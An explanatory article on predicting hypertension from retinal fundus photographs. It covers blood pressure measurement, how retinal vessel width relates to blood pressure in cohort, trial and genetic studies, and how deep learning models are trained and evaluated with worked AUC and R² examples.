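# Predicting hypertension from photographs of the retina

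## Hypertension, the retina and the case for a photograph

Researchers train deep learning models to predict hypertension (persistently high blood pressure) from fundus photographs, which are colour photographs of the back of the eye. Deep learning is a method in which a large network of adjustable numbers learns a task from examples. Given a photograph, a model estimates either the person's blood pressure or the probability that they have hypertension. High blood pressure gradually damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and a camera can photograph these vessels directly through the pupil. Unlike many of the things researchers try to read from the eye, blood pressure already has a cheap and direct test, an inflatable cuff around the arm.

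### Blood pressure and its measurement

Pressure in the arteries rises and falls with each heartbeat. Systolic pressure is the highest pressure, reached as the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure is the lowest, reached between beats. Doctors write the two together in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), so 120/80 means a systolic pressure of 120 and a diastolic pressure of 80.

Risk rises gradually with blood pressure, and guidelines set the threshold for hypertension at different points. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Global report on hypertension 2025* (2025) defines clinical hypertension in adults as a systolic reading of at least 140 mmHg or a diastolic reading of at least 90 mmHg on each of two different days. American cardiology guidelines have used 130/80 since 2017, so a person at 135/85 has hypertension under those guidelines but not under WHO's definition. Both systolic thresholds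 are above the level with the lowest risk of death, which WHO puts at about 110 to 115 mmHg. When counting cases in whole populations, WHO doesn't require readings on a second day and includes everyone who takes medication for hypertension, whatever their current reading.

By that rule, 1.4 billion adults aged 30 to 79 had hypertension in 2024, a third of the age group. The share has hardly changed since 1990, when it was 32%, but population growth and ageing have more than doubled the number from 650 million. WHO estimates that 600 million of them have no diagnosis. Another 160 million are diagnosed but untreated, 310 million take medication but still have high readings, and 320 million, or 23%, have their blood pressure under control. The figures are projections from the work of the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, an international network of health researchers. WHO's *World Hypertension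 Day 2026* (2026) also gives a total of 1.4 billion and a control rate of about one in four.

Many people with hypertension go undiagnosed because it usually causes no symptoms. Someone can live with it for years and learn of it only after a stroke or a heart attack. WHO's estimates imply that 43% of people with hypertension are unaware of it, although its 2026 page states that most do not know they have it. *Hypertension prevalence, detection, treatment and control among 1.4 million adults in England* describes the Our Future Health study, which measured the blood pressure of 1,428,494 adults at enrolment clinics between 2022 and 2025. Broderick (2026) reported the result in the press under the title *Nearly 6 in 10 people with high blood pressure don't know it*. The study took readings at one visit, so some of the people it counted as undiagnosed would probably have had normal readings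 on another day.

A single reading is a poor guide to usual pressure because pressure changes all day, with exertion, talking, cold, pain and sleep. If a person's usual systolic pressure is 135 mmHg and single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg (a round figure, for illustration), about three readings in ten will reach the threshold of 140. Requiring high readings on two separate days cuts the chance of a false diagnosis to about one in ten, if the two readings are independent. But the same rule would miss someone whose usual pressure is 145 slightly more than half of the time.

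Averaging repeated clinic readings does not remove every error in measuring blood pressure. In white-coat hypertension, a person's pressure is high in the clinic and normal elsewhere. In masked hypertension, it is normal in the clinic and high in daily life, so the clinic reading is falsely reassuring. In *HyMNet*, a paper on a hypertension model from Saudi Arabia, Baharoon, Almatar and colleagues (2024) use both conditions to argue for examining the blood vessels as well as taking cuff readings.

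Doctors can already address this by measuring blood pressure outside the clinic. Patients can take readings at home or wear an ambulatory monitor, a cuff that inflates by itself at intervals through the day and often the night. In the University of Oxford's *Night time blood pressure assessment important in diagnosing hypertension*, Laura Armitage, a general practitioner and researcher, points out that daytime readings miss people whose pressure rises at night, who are among the patients at highest risk. Population estimates need a similar correction. In *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England*, Castanon, Hughes and colleagues (2026) took people aged 40 and over in a national health survey who had no diagnosis of hypertension, and applied an algorithm that allows for the difference between clinic readings and readings taken elsewhere.

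### What a fundus photograph shows

To take a fundus photograph, an operator lines up a special camera with the pupil and fires a flash, and the camera captures the light that the back of the eye reflects. A typical image covers an angle of 45 degrees and shows the optic disc, a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, the darker area that provides sharp central vision. Vessels branch from the disc across an orange-red background. The arterioles, which carry blood into the retina, look thinner and brighter than the venules, which carry it out.

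These vessels interest doctors outside ophthalmology because they resemble the small vessels of the brain, heart and kidneys, which are much harder to image. In their review, *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) use this resemblance as the basis for assessing vascular disease from the eye.

Hypertensive retinopathy is clinically visible damage to the retina from high blood pressure. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) illustrate its signs in *Research progress in deep learning-based fundus image analysis*. Long-standing high pressure thickens the walls of the arterioles, which narrows the channel for blood and lowers the ratio of arteriole width to venule width. Where a stiffened arteriole crosses a venule, it can pinch or deflect the venule, a sign called arteriovenous nicking.

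Hypertension can also make capillary walls bulge into microaneurysms, which appear as red dots less than an eighth of a millimetre across. Vessels may bleed into the retina or leak fats and proteins that settle as yellowish exudates. Whitish patches called cotton wool spots mark places where nerve fibres have lost their blood supply. In severe hypertension, the optic disc can swell. Several of these lesions also occur in diabetes, so finding them in a photograph does not establish the cause.

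Most people with hypertension have no retinopathy that a clinician would notice, so predicting hypertension from a retinal photograph is a different problem from detecting retinopathy. A model that detects retinopathy is trained to reproduce an expert's judgement of the damage visible in the photograph. Labels for hypertension come instead from a blood pressure cuff or a medical record, and the photograph may not contain the information needed to predict them. If it does, the signal is presumably in differences too slight or too spread out for a person to grade, such as a small narrowing of many arterioles at once.

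### How a network learns from labelled photographs

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Baharoon and colleagues shrank their images to 512 by 512 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, which makes 786,432 numbers per image. A neural network repeatedly multiplies and adds these numbers to produce a single number, such as a 0.7 probability of hypertension. The multipliers, called weights, usually number in the millions and start out either random or taken from a network trained on an earlier task.

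Training adjusts the network's weights. The computer runs a photograph through the network and compares the output with the label, which records whether that person has hypertension. If the label is "hypertension", an output of 0.3 is too low. The computer then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would have brought the output closer to the label, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. After many passes over thousands of photographs, the outputs fit the labels much better. Nobody specifies that arteriole width matters, but if width helps predict hypertension, training will tend to produce weights that respond to it.

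A network can fit its training examples by memorising them, so researchers keep some people's photographs out of training. Baharoon and colleagues had 5,016 photographs from 1,243 people. They used about 60% of the data for training, 20% for choosing between versions of the model, and 20% for the final test. They kept all of a person's photographs in the same portion, because otherwise the network might have trained on someone's left eye and recognised the right eye in the test.

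A few thousand images is a small training set for this kind of learning. Researchers often rotate, flip or blur the images at random during training so that the network does not depend on details such as orientation or sharpness. They also often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images without labels for the specific task. Baharoon and colleagues started from RETFound, which other researchers had pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images.

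The labels matter as much as the network, because the network learns to reproduce them. In a Saudi study, Baharoon and colleagues counted a person as hypertensive if the eye doctor's notes recorded a history of hypertension, at least three high readings, or treatment for it. They also describe an earlier study from central China, in which Zhang and colleagues used only the readings and counted anyone above 140 systolic or above 90 diastolic. A woman whose tablets keep her at 125/75 has hypertension under the Saudi definition but not the Chinese one. Two models can therefore both be described as predicting hypertension even though they have learned to classify people differently. If the label comes from a single clinic reading, it also includes any error in that reading, including white-coat cases.

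Training also rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it is related to blood pressure. In the Saudi data, people with hypertension were 62 years old on average and 96% had diabetes, compared with 53 years and 64% for the others. A network could do fairly well on such data by recognising an ageing eye or diabetic damage, without detecting any effect of blood pressure. A careful study therefore compares its image model with a demographic baseline, a simple model given only facts such as age and sex.

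### How studies score a model

When a model outputs a probability or a risk score, the usual measure of its performance is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. For example, a model might give three people with hypertension scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three people without it scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The person with hypertension has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs with one person from each group, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

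The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved all six, the AUC would still be 0.78, but the scores would no longer work as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed values, and a model with a high AUC can still be poorly calibrated.

Reported AUCs are much higher for detecting severe hypertensive retinopathy than for predicting hypertension itself. Baharoon and colleagues cite a network by Cen and colleagues that reached 0.99 for severe retinopathy on 60,445 test images from several hospitals. For hypertension, they report that Zhang and colleagues reached 0.766 on a dataset of 1,222 images. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ and severe retinopathy is the easiest grade to spot. Still, given one person with hypertension and one without, a model with an AUC of 0.766 ranks the wrong person higher nearly a quarter of the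 time.

Models that estimate the pressure itself need other measures. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the predicted and the measured value, ignoring its direction. The MAE has the advantage of being in mmHg, but it is hard to judge without knowing how much people in the group differ from each other. R², the share of variance explained, takes that into account:

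R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the group's average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1. A model only as accurate as always predicting the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². The example below applies a model to two groups of three people. Systolic pressures are in mmHg, and the average in each group is 140.

| Person | Varied group: measured | Varied group: predicted | Similar group: measured | Similar group: predicted | Gap in both groups |
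|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 126 | 134 | 140 | 6 |
| B | 140 | 138 | 140 | 138 | 2 |
| C | 160 | 150 | 146 | 136 | 10 |

The MAE is 6 mmHg in both groups. In the varied group, the squared errors add up to 140 and the squared distances from the average to 800, so R² is about 0.83. In the similar group, the squared errors also add up to 140, but the squared distances add up to only 72, so R² falls to −0.94. Predicting 140 mmHg for everyone in the similar group would have given an MAE of 4 mmHg, lower than the model's 6. An MAE that looks small may therefore come from a group whose blood pressures hardly differ.

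### Why use a photograph at all

Part of the appeal is that many of the photographs already exist. Health services in several countries regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to look for diabetic retinopathy, and software can already read the images. Li and colleagues date the first US approval of an AI device for this purpose, IDx-DR, to 2018. A second model could run on the same picture and flag possible hypertension with no extra visit. Diabetes and high blood pressure often occur together, so people in these programmes are worth checking, but good diabetes care already includes regular blood pressure checks. The proposal would help more where eye screening reaches people whom the rest of the health service misses, or among opticians' customers who seldom see a doctor.

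A more ambitious argument is biological. A cuff measures blood pressure at one moment, whereas the walls of the arterioles thicken over years. If the retina shows the effects of long-term pressure, a photograph might reveal errors in clinic readings, because masked hypertension would leave a mark on the vessels and white-coat hypertension would leave little. Baharoon and colleagues similarly argue that the state of the small vessels may reflect cardiovascular risk better than an outpatient reading does. Long-term cohort studies can test whether pressure changes the vessels in this way. Whether a model can use the change is harder to establish, because a model trained and scored on single clinic readings can score well by reproducing their errors. A proper test needs ambulatory or repeated measurements as the standard.

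In the African Region, up to 44% of adults aged 30 to 79 have hypertension, according to WHO Africa's *World Hypertension Day 2026* (2026), and in most of the region's countries fewer than half of those affected have a diagnosis. Where clinicians are few, a camera in a vision centre or mobile unit could take pictures for software to read without a specialist present. Agrawal and colleagues make this case in a table that rates conventional screening as moderate to high in cost, and AI reading of retinal images as cheap per person once the system exists. But their conventional approach includes blood tests, heart tracings and brain scans as well as the cuff. For hypertension alone, the comparison favours the cuff, which costs far less than a fundus camera. WHO lists a lack of validated blood pressure devices among the common gaps in national programmes, but a country that cannot supply cuffs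 will not find cameras easier to supply.

The obvious objection to using a photograph is that a cuff is cheap, takes a few minutes and measures blood pressure itself. Anyone sitting in front of a fundus camera could have their pressure taken in the same chair, and WHO already recommends that all health facilities measure the blood pressure of their adult patients, which would cover eye clinics. A positive result from a photograph would also have to be followed by a cuff measurement, because guidelines define hypertension by the cuff. So a photograph can help only by leading people to a cuff measurement they would not otherwise have had, or by adding information about the past that the cuff lacks. Evidence is needed to show whether it does either.

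A tool that found everyone with hypertension would still solve only part of the problem. Of the roughly 1.07 billion people whose hypertension is not under control, about 600 million are undiagnosed. The rest have a diagnosis but need effective treatment. WHO found that only 28% of low-income countries report that all five essential types of blood pressure medicine are generally available.

The benefit of screening a whole population for hypertension is uncertain, whatever the method. According to *Hypertension (adult)*, the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises the British health services, reviewed the question in February 2026 and did not recommend a programme. It found no population-based trial of screening for hypertension, and no study comparing people diagnosed through screening with people diagnosed in other ways. One community study had reduced hospital admissions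 for cardiovascular disease, but it combined several interventions, and the committee could not tell which had worked. The committee now prefers to consider blood pressure as part of screening for cardiovascular risk. WHO's advice to measure patients who have already come to a clinic is compatible with this, since doing so is a smaller undertaking than inviting a whole population. Flagging hypertension on existing diabetic eye photographs would be closer to the WHO model, while photographing the general public would lack trial evidence, as screening with a cuff does.

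## Cohorts and a trial: how blood pressure changes retinal vessels

Before anyone trained a neural network on fundus photographs, researchers measured the vessels in them and compared the measurements with blood pressure. This work is the clearest evidence that the retina reflects blood pressure, because the researchers chose the feature in advance and others can repeat the measurement. It also helps to answer whether past high blood pressure leaves lasting changes in the retina, which is part of the case for using a photograph.

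### Measuring the width of a vessel

Retinal vessels get thinner as they branch away from the optic disc, so their widths are comparable only if measured in the same place. The usual place is a ring between half a disc diameter and one disc diameter from the disc's edge. In *Assessing the Causality between Blood Pressure and Retinal Vascular Caliber*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2016) used the standard procedure on photographs of 6,528 adults in Singapore. A grader working with a computer program measured the vessels crossing the ring, and a formula combined the widths of the six widest arterioles into one number and those of the six widest venules into another.

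The formula estimates how wide a parent vessel would have to be to supply its branches. Vargas-Quiros, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *retinalysis-vascx*, give it in the description of their free software for measuring retinal vessels. Two branches of widths d₁ and d₂ have a parent of width:

d = c × √(d₁² + d₂²)

The constant c is 0.88 for arterioles and 0.95 for venules. The software applies the formula to pairs of vessels, then to pairs of the results, until one width remains. If all six arterioles are 80 micrometres (μm, thousandths of a millimetre) wide, the three pairs give three widths of about 100 μm. Two of these combine to give 124 μm, which combines with the third to give 140 μm.

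This final width is the central retinal arteriolar equivalent (CRAE), and the corresponding width for venules is the central retinal venular equivalent (CRVE). In *Dietary Vitamins A, C, and Potassium Intake*, a study of diet and vessel width in 548 people, CRAE averaged 132 μm and CRVE 192 μm. The standard deviation (SD) of CRAE was 15.5 μm, so about two thirds of people were within 15.5 μm of the average.

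Graders can get nearly the same result when they measure a photograph twice. When the Singapore grader did this with 70 photographs, the agreement score was 0.98 for arterioles and 0.99 for venules, where 1 is perfect. But repeat measurements of the same photograph don't show how the camera or changes in the eye affect the results. When Vargas-Quiros and colleagues compared photographs of the same eye from different cameras, agreement varied a good deal between vessel measures.

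A photograph also records width in pixels, and the conversion to micrometres depends on the optics of the eye. Kirin, Nagy and colleagues (2017), in *Determinants of retinal microvascular features and their relationships in two European populations*, used one conversion factor for everybody, calculated by assuming that the average optic disc is 1,800 μm across. Arteriolar and venular widths then varied with the length of the eyeball, which is unrelated to blood pressure. The arteriole-venule ratio (AVR), which is CRAE divided by CRVE, did not vary with eye length, because an error in magnification changes both widths by the same factor and cancels out. But the ratio falls when venules widen as well as when arterioles narrow, so a low AVR alone doesn't show which has happened.

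### Why arterioles narrow

Arterioles have muscle in their walls. When blood pressure rises, the muscle contracts and narrows the vessel, which keeps blood flow through the tissue steady. If the pressure stays high, the wall can change until the vessel is narrow even when the muscle is relaxed. Venules have much less muscle, and blood reaches them only after its pressure has dropped in the smaller vessels, so there is less reason to expect them to respond.

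Narrowing of the arterioles can in turn raise blood pressure. The resistance of a small tube is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its width, so a vessel that loses 10% of its width resists flow about 50% more. If arterioles all over the body narrow, the heart has to pump against higher resistance. Narrow arterioles could therefore be a result of hypertension, a cause of it, or both. *Prospective cohort study of retinal vessel diameters and risk of hypertension* investigates which comes first.

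Surveys that measure vessels and blood pressure on the same day consistently find narrower arterioles in people with higher pressure. *Update on retinal vascular caliber*, a review, cites a pooled analysis of 19,633 people in which arterioles were 2.0 to 2.4 μm narrower for every extra 10 mmHg. In Singapore the figure was 1.4 μm per 10 mmHg of systolic pressure and 3.0 μm per 10 mmHg of diastolic pressure. *Associations of Retinal Microvascular Diameters and Tortuosity With Blood Pressure* (Tapp, Owen and colleagues, 2019) found a difference of 0.9 μm per 10 mmHg systolic among 54,714 people in UK Biobank, a long-term study of volunteers in Britain. The software used in that study averaged vessel width across the whole photograph, including small branches, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

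The relationship between blood pressure and vessel width is weaker in older people. *Update on retinal vascular caliber* attributes this to hardened vessel walls that can no longer adapt to pressure. This is a problem for detecting hypertension from vessel width, since hypertension becomes more common with age.

Blood pressure is also not the only influence on the vessels. *Relative importance of systemic determinants of retinal arteriolar and venular caliber* (Liew, Sharrett and colleagues, 2008) compared possible influences in 8,794 participants of an American heart study. Current blood pressure was the factor most strongly linked to narrow arterioles, followed by low albumin (a blood protein), alcohol and body weight. Smoking was most strongly linked to wide venules, followed by blood pressure, then signs of inflammation and obesity. Surveys have found different relationships between blood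 pressure and venule width. Li and colleagues' Singapore paper lists some in which venules were narrower at higher pressure, some with no relationship, and one in which they were wider.

### Narrow arterioles before hypertension

A survey done on one day can't show whether narrowed retinal vessels or high blood pressure came first. Researchers can find out with a cohort study, in which they photograph the retinas of people without hypertension and follow them to see who develops it.

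Ding, Wai and colleagues (2014), in *Retinal vascular caliber and the development of hypertension*, pooled the individual records of six such cohorts. The 10,229 participants had no hypertension, diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start. Typical follow-up ranged from 2.9 to 10 years across the cohorts, and 2,599 participants developed hypertension. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of developing hypertension were 1.29 times as high for every 20 μm narrower a person's arterioles were (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.39), and 1.14 times as high for every 20 μm wider their venules were (1.06 to 1.23).

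About a quarter of the participants developed hypertension. People with arterioles 20 μm narrower, a difference of more than one SD, had 1.29 times the odds of developing it, which would move a person's risk from 25% to about 30%. Their systolic pressure rose by only 1.12 mmHg more over five years.

A serious objection is that people with narrow vessels may already have had higher blood pressure. Someone at 135 mmHg is below the 140 threshold for hypertension, but is much closer to it than someone at 110 and is likely to have narrower arterioles. Two cohort studies dealt with this by adjusting for earlier blood pressure. *Retinal vessel diameters and risk of hypertension* (2009) followed a multi-ethnic American cohort. Each standard deviation of arteriolar narrowing was associated with 1.20 times the odds of hypertension, after adjusting for average pressure at the first two examinations.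 In *Retinal arteriolar diameter and risk for hypertension*, the fifth of participants with the lowest arteriole-venule ratio had 1.62 times the odds of the fifth with the highest, after adjusting for average pressure over the previous six years.

Adjusting for recorded blood pressure reduces this problem but can't remove it completely, because clinic readings are noisy. Among people with the same recorded pressure, some have a higher usual pressure, which may have narrowed their arterioles. If so, the cohort results would mean that vessel width reflects differences in usual pressure that a few readings miss. This explanation would favor using photographs for prediction, but it wouldn't support the idea that narrow arterioles cause hypertension.

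Xue, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retinal vessel caliber and tortuosity and prediction of 5-year incidence of hypertension*, report much larger effects. They used a neural network to trace the vessels in retinal photographs of 9,230 people in a community study. Of the 6,813 who began without hypertension, 1,279 (18.8%) developed it within five years. The 5% of people with the narrowest arterioles had 17.1 times the risk of the 5% with the widest (confidence interval 7.9 to 37.2). The 5% with the widest venules had 2.3 times the risk of the 5% with the narrowest.

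The 17-fold figure compares the 5% of people with the narrowest arterioles to the 5% with the widest. Even allowing for that, it is hard to reconcile with the pooled cohorts. If arteriolar width has an SD of 15.5 μm, the two groups' average widths differ by about 64 μm. Extrapolated to that difference, Ding and colleagues' result predicts only a little more than double the odds. The two analyses differ in population, software and adjustment, and any of these might contribute to the gap. The pooled estimate is the safer guide to the size of the effect because it rests on six cohorts and has a much narrower interval.

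Xue and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.791 for predicting who would develop hypertension within five years, and 0.839 for severe hypertension. We can't attribute this performance to the vessels without comparing it with a baseline that uses demographics and starting blood pressure.

They also measured tortuosity, which is how much a vessel twists. Venules were more twisted in people who had hypertension at the start, but tortuosity did not predict new cases. Tortuosity may therefore increase only after blood pressure has risen.

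### Lowering the pressure in a randomised trial

Cohort studies have shown that narrow retinal arterioles often come before a diagnosis of hypertension. They can't establish that blood pressure changes the vessels, because people with high and low pressure also differ in weight, diet, income and many other ways. Some of these differences go unrecorded, and researchers can adjust only for those they have measured well.

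A randomised trial avoids this difficulty. Because chance decides who gets which treatment, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. A later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

ESPRIT was a randomised trial of blood pressure treatment at 116 sites in China. It enrolled 11,255 people aged 50 or over with a systolic pressure of 130 to 180 mmHg and a high risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors treated half to a systolic target below 120 mmHg (the intensive group) and the other half to below 140 (the standard group). Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Intensive Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment on Retinal Microvasculature*, took fundus photographs at 17 of the sites about three years after treatment began. They had usable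 photographs from 1,081 people, 555 in the intensive group and 526 in the standard group. Both groups had started at about 147 mmHg. The intensive group then settled at around 120 and the standard group at around 135, so their pressures had differed by about 15 mmHg for most of the three years before the photographs.

Software traced the vessels and calculated 25 measures. Neither the photographers nor the image analyst knew who was in which group. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the arteriole-venule ratio, which was 0.16 SD higher in the intensive group (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.28). The table gives the results for other measures, adjusted for age and sex. Density is the share of the retina that vessels cover, and fractal dimension describes how intricately they branch.

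| Difference, intensive minus standard, in SDs (95% confidence interval) | Arterioles | Venules |
|---|---|---|
| Width (CRAE or CRVE) | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.25) | −0.05 (−0.16 to 0.07) |
| Area density | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10) |
| Fractal dimension | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.28) | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| Tortuosity: turning angle | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.02) | −0.13 (−0.25 to −0.01) |
| Tortuosity: linear regression | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.06) |

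Intensive treatment left people with wider, denser and more branched arterioles. Venules did not differ in width, density or branching, which is consistent with their lack of the muscle that responds to pressure. The turning angle, one measure of tortuosity, was smaller in both arterioles and venules. The other measure showed no clear difference in either, so the evidence on tortuosity is weaker than that on width, density and branching.

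The effects are modest. If arteriolar width has an SD of 15.5 μm, a difference of 0.14 SD is about 2 μm. Over 15 mmHg, that is about 1.4 μm per 10 mmHg, which matches the systolic figure from Singapore but is less than the 2.0 to 2.4 μm in the pooled surveys. This conversion is rough because the SD comes from a different group of people.

Several features of the trial weaken the result somewhat. Wang and colleagues did not correct for testing 25 measures, and about one in twenty would pass the usual threshold of significance by chance. Eleven passed, many more than expected by chance, but measures such as density and branching overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. The analysis mainly used right eyes. In left eyes, the difference in the arteriole-venule ratio was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.13), though the two eyes did not differ significantly from each other.

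Nearly half of the participants at the 17 sites did not consent to photography, and they knew which treatment they were on when they decided. Randomisation guarantees balance only among everyone randomised, and the photographed groups differed slightly in age and in the proportion of women. Wang and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and found similar results in a further analysis that gave more weight to photographed participants who resembled those not photographed.

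The trial treated patients with drugs, and some blood pressure drugs relax arterioles directly. The researchers found no sign that any class of drug affected the ratio other than by lowering blood pressure, but the trial was not designed to separate these effects.

### Whether the eye keeps a lasting record

In the trial, three years of better treatment had about the same effect on the arteriole-venule ratio in people with at least ten years of hypertension (0.16 SD) as in those with fewer (0.15 SD). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the retina keeps a permanent record of blood pressure, since treatment should then have made little difference to people with long-standing hypertension.

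There were no photographs from the start of the trial, so the intensive group's arterioles may have widened, or they may have stayed the same while the standard group's kept narrowing. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they describe as a reversal of narrowing. The review *Non-Invasive Retinal Vessel Analysis as a Predictor for Cardiovascular Disease* provides some support. It describes a six-month treatment programme for 189 patients, in which blood pressure returned to the normal range in 74% of them, and this return was associated with wider arterioles.

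If arterioles widen again within months or a few years, their width reflects something like a person's average pressure over a recent period. That could be useful, because an average over months is steadier than a single cuff reading, but it would be of little use for estimating someone's pressure ten years ago. The widening would also be a problem for models trained on hypertension labels from medical records, since a patient whose tablets have worked for years may be labelled hypertensive but have arterioles that look nearly normal. Other damage, such as thickened walls, may last longer than the narrowing, but the trial did not measure it.

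### Genetic evidence on direction

ESPRIT tested whether blood pressure affects the vessels, but it could not test whether narrow arterioles raise pressure, because no treatment narrows arterioles without other effects. Geneticists study both directions using Mendelian randomisation. People inherit gene variants that slightly raise or lower their blood pressure, and which variants they inherit does not depend on how they later eat, smoke or exercise. If carriers of pressure-raising variants also have narrower arterioles, pressure probably narrows arterioles, provided that the variants affect the vessels only through pressure.

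Li and colleagues applied the method to 6,528 people in Singapore, using ten variants. Each 10 mmHg of genetically higher diastolic pressure was associated with arterioles 4.5 μm narrower (P = 0.01). The result for systolic pressure was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and they found no effect on venules. They called this weak evidence of a causal effect, and a study of this size with so few variants was unlikely to produce strong evidence.

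Larger studies have since used UK Biobank. In *Deep Learning of the Retina Enables Phenome- and Genome-Wide Analyses*, a systolic pressure genetically higher by 10 mmHg lowered vessel density by 0.09 SD and fractal dimension by 0.13 SD. These effects of a lifelong difference in pressure are about as large as those of three years of treatment in ESPRIT, where a 15 mmHg difference changed the fractal dimension of arterioles by 0.17 SD, or 0.11 SD per 10 mmHg. The two studies measured different sets of vessels, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that treatment can undo much of what pressure does to the branching of arterioles.

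Ortín Vela, Beyeler and colleagues (2024), in *Phenotypic and genetic characteristics of retinal vascular parameters*, tested whether blood pressure affects 17 vessel measures and whether those measures affect blood pressure, using photographs of about 71,000 people. Pressure affected many of the measures, including the width and density of arterioles. Only the arteriole-venule ratio had an effect on pressure that survived correction for the number of tests, with a lower ratio leading to higher pressure. Niu, Li and colleagues, in *Comprehensive genome-wide analysis of retinal vessel caliber reveals microvascular-blood pressure pathways*, studied 36,223 people and found that arteriolar width and blood pressure each affect the other. They found no effect in either direction for venular width.

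The evidence on tortuosity is less settled. Jiang, Hysi and colleagues (2023), in *GWAS on retinal vasculometry phenotypes*, found that variants for twisted arterioles raise diastolic pressure, but found no effect of pressure on twisting. Ortín Vela and colleagues found that systolic pressure does make vessels more twisted, while the effect they saw of twisting on pressure did not survive correction. Both teams used UK Biobank, so the disagreement comes more from their methods than from the people they studied. Jiang and colleagues also found that the variants with the greatest influence on twisting had little or no effect on pressure, which suggests that several biological routes are mixed together. They could not test arteriolar width because they had found only two genetic regions linked to it, compared with 89 for arteriolar twisting.

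The genetic studies agree most closely that higher blood pressure narrows retinal arterioles, the finding that matters most for prediction from photographs. The evidence that narrow retinal arterioles raise blood pressure is weaker. They are far too small a part of the circulation to do so, and a genetic variant that seems to act through them more likely narrows arterioles throughout the body, including those visible in a retinal photograph.

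### From group averages to one person

A vessel measurement may be poor at identifying people with hypertension even if blood pressure does affect the vessels. *Evaluation of the Retinal Vasculature in Hypertension and Chronic Kidney Disease* studied elderly Irish nuns. Those with hypertension had arterioles 3.6 μm narrower on average than the others, and 2.2 μm narrower (P = 0.002) after adjustment for age, other illnesses, medication and the width of the venules. But if individual widths vary with an SD of 15.5 μm, the two groups overlap almost completely, and a test based on the unadjusted difference would have an AUC of about 0.57, little better than guessing.

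Most of the variation in arteriolar width between people comes from sources other than blood pressure. According to Kirin and colleagues, genes account for 56% to 70% of it in twin studies, and differences in eye length add more. A person born with wide arterioles may therefore have hypertension and still have wider arterioles than someone without it. The strongest association that Ortín Vela and colleagues found between blood pressure and an arteriolar measure was −0.18, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This accounts for about 3% of the variation in blood pressure.

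Better measurements improve on this. *Association between hypertension and retinal vascular features in ultra-widefield fundus imaging* reports a study of 440 people in their fifties, using a camera that captures much more of the retina than a standard one. A ratio of arteriole to venule widths in the outer retina separated people with hypertension from the rest with an AUC of 0.73 in left eyes but 0.64 in right eyes. Age probably explains little of the result, because the age range was narrow. Both eyes receive blood at much the same pressure, so the gap between them shows how much anatomy and measurement error affect the result for any one photograph. Deep learning models start from the whole image, and can in principle combine width, density, branching and features that no one has thought to measure.

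## Model-building studies: what networks predict from the image

Deep learning studies use the whole photograph as input instead of chosen measurements such as vessel width. This work began with a study that Google researchers published in 2017. Other teams have since used different populations, larger pretrained networks and several definitions of hypertension.

### From a camera and a cuff to a trained model

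Training a network requires a photograph and a label from each person, ideally collected at the same visit. For *Prediction of hypertension, hyperglycemia and dyslipidemia from retinal fundus photographs* (2020), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues recruited 625 villagers in Henan, central China. Medical students took seated blood pressure readings with an automatic cuff, and the team photographed both eyes. UK Biobank likewise photographed its volunteers' eyes at the same visit as their other measurements.

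The researchers then discard poor photographs. *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification* (Zhao, Yong and colleagues, 2026) used UK Biobank photographs to predict a general score of heart health. The quality-control software found no usable photograph for 9,822 of 68,477 people, or about one in seven. Those people are unlikely to be a random sample, because cloudy lenses spoil photographs and, like hypertension, become more common with age. A model's published accuracy therefore applies to people with usable photographs.

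When researchers set aside data for testing, they need to divide it by person, not by photograph, so that nobody appears in both the training and the test data. Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, compared two ways of dividing 20,351 photographs, using a model for 15 conditions. They first divided the photographs at random. Then they used vessel patterns to find photographs that probably came from the same person, and kept those together. With the second method, the mean AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934. Average precision, which depends on how many of the flagged cases are genuine, fell from 0.976 to 0.642.

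Most teams start from a pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues started from Inception-v3, which had learned to classify more than a million pictures of everyday objects. Foundation models for the eye learn from retinal images instead. RETFound learned to reconstruct images with most of their area hidden. This training needs no labels, and a network can only reconstruct the images well if its weights capture how vessels run and branch.

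The researchers then adapt the pretrained network to blood pressure, a step called fine-tuning. They can adjust every weight, or freeze the pretrained part and train only a small final stage that turns its output into a prediction. Zhang and colleagues chose freezing, which suits small datasets because it leaves fewer weights to fit. Adjusting every weight lets the network learn features that the earlier task did not need. In both cases, researchers usually stop training when accuracy on a separate tuning set stops improving, which limits memorisation of the training images.

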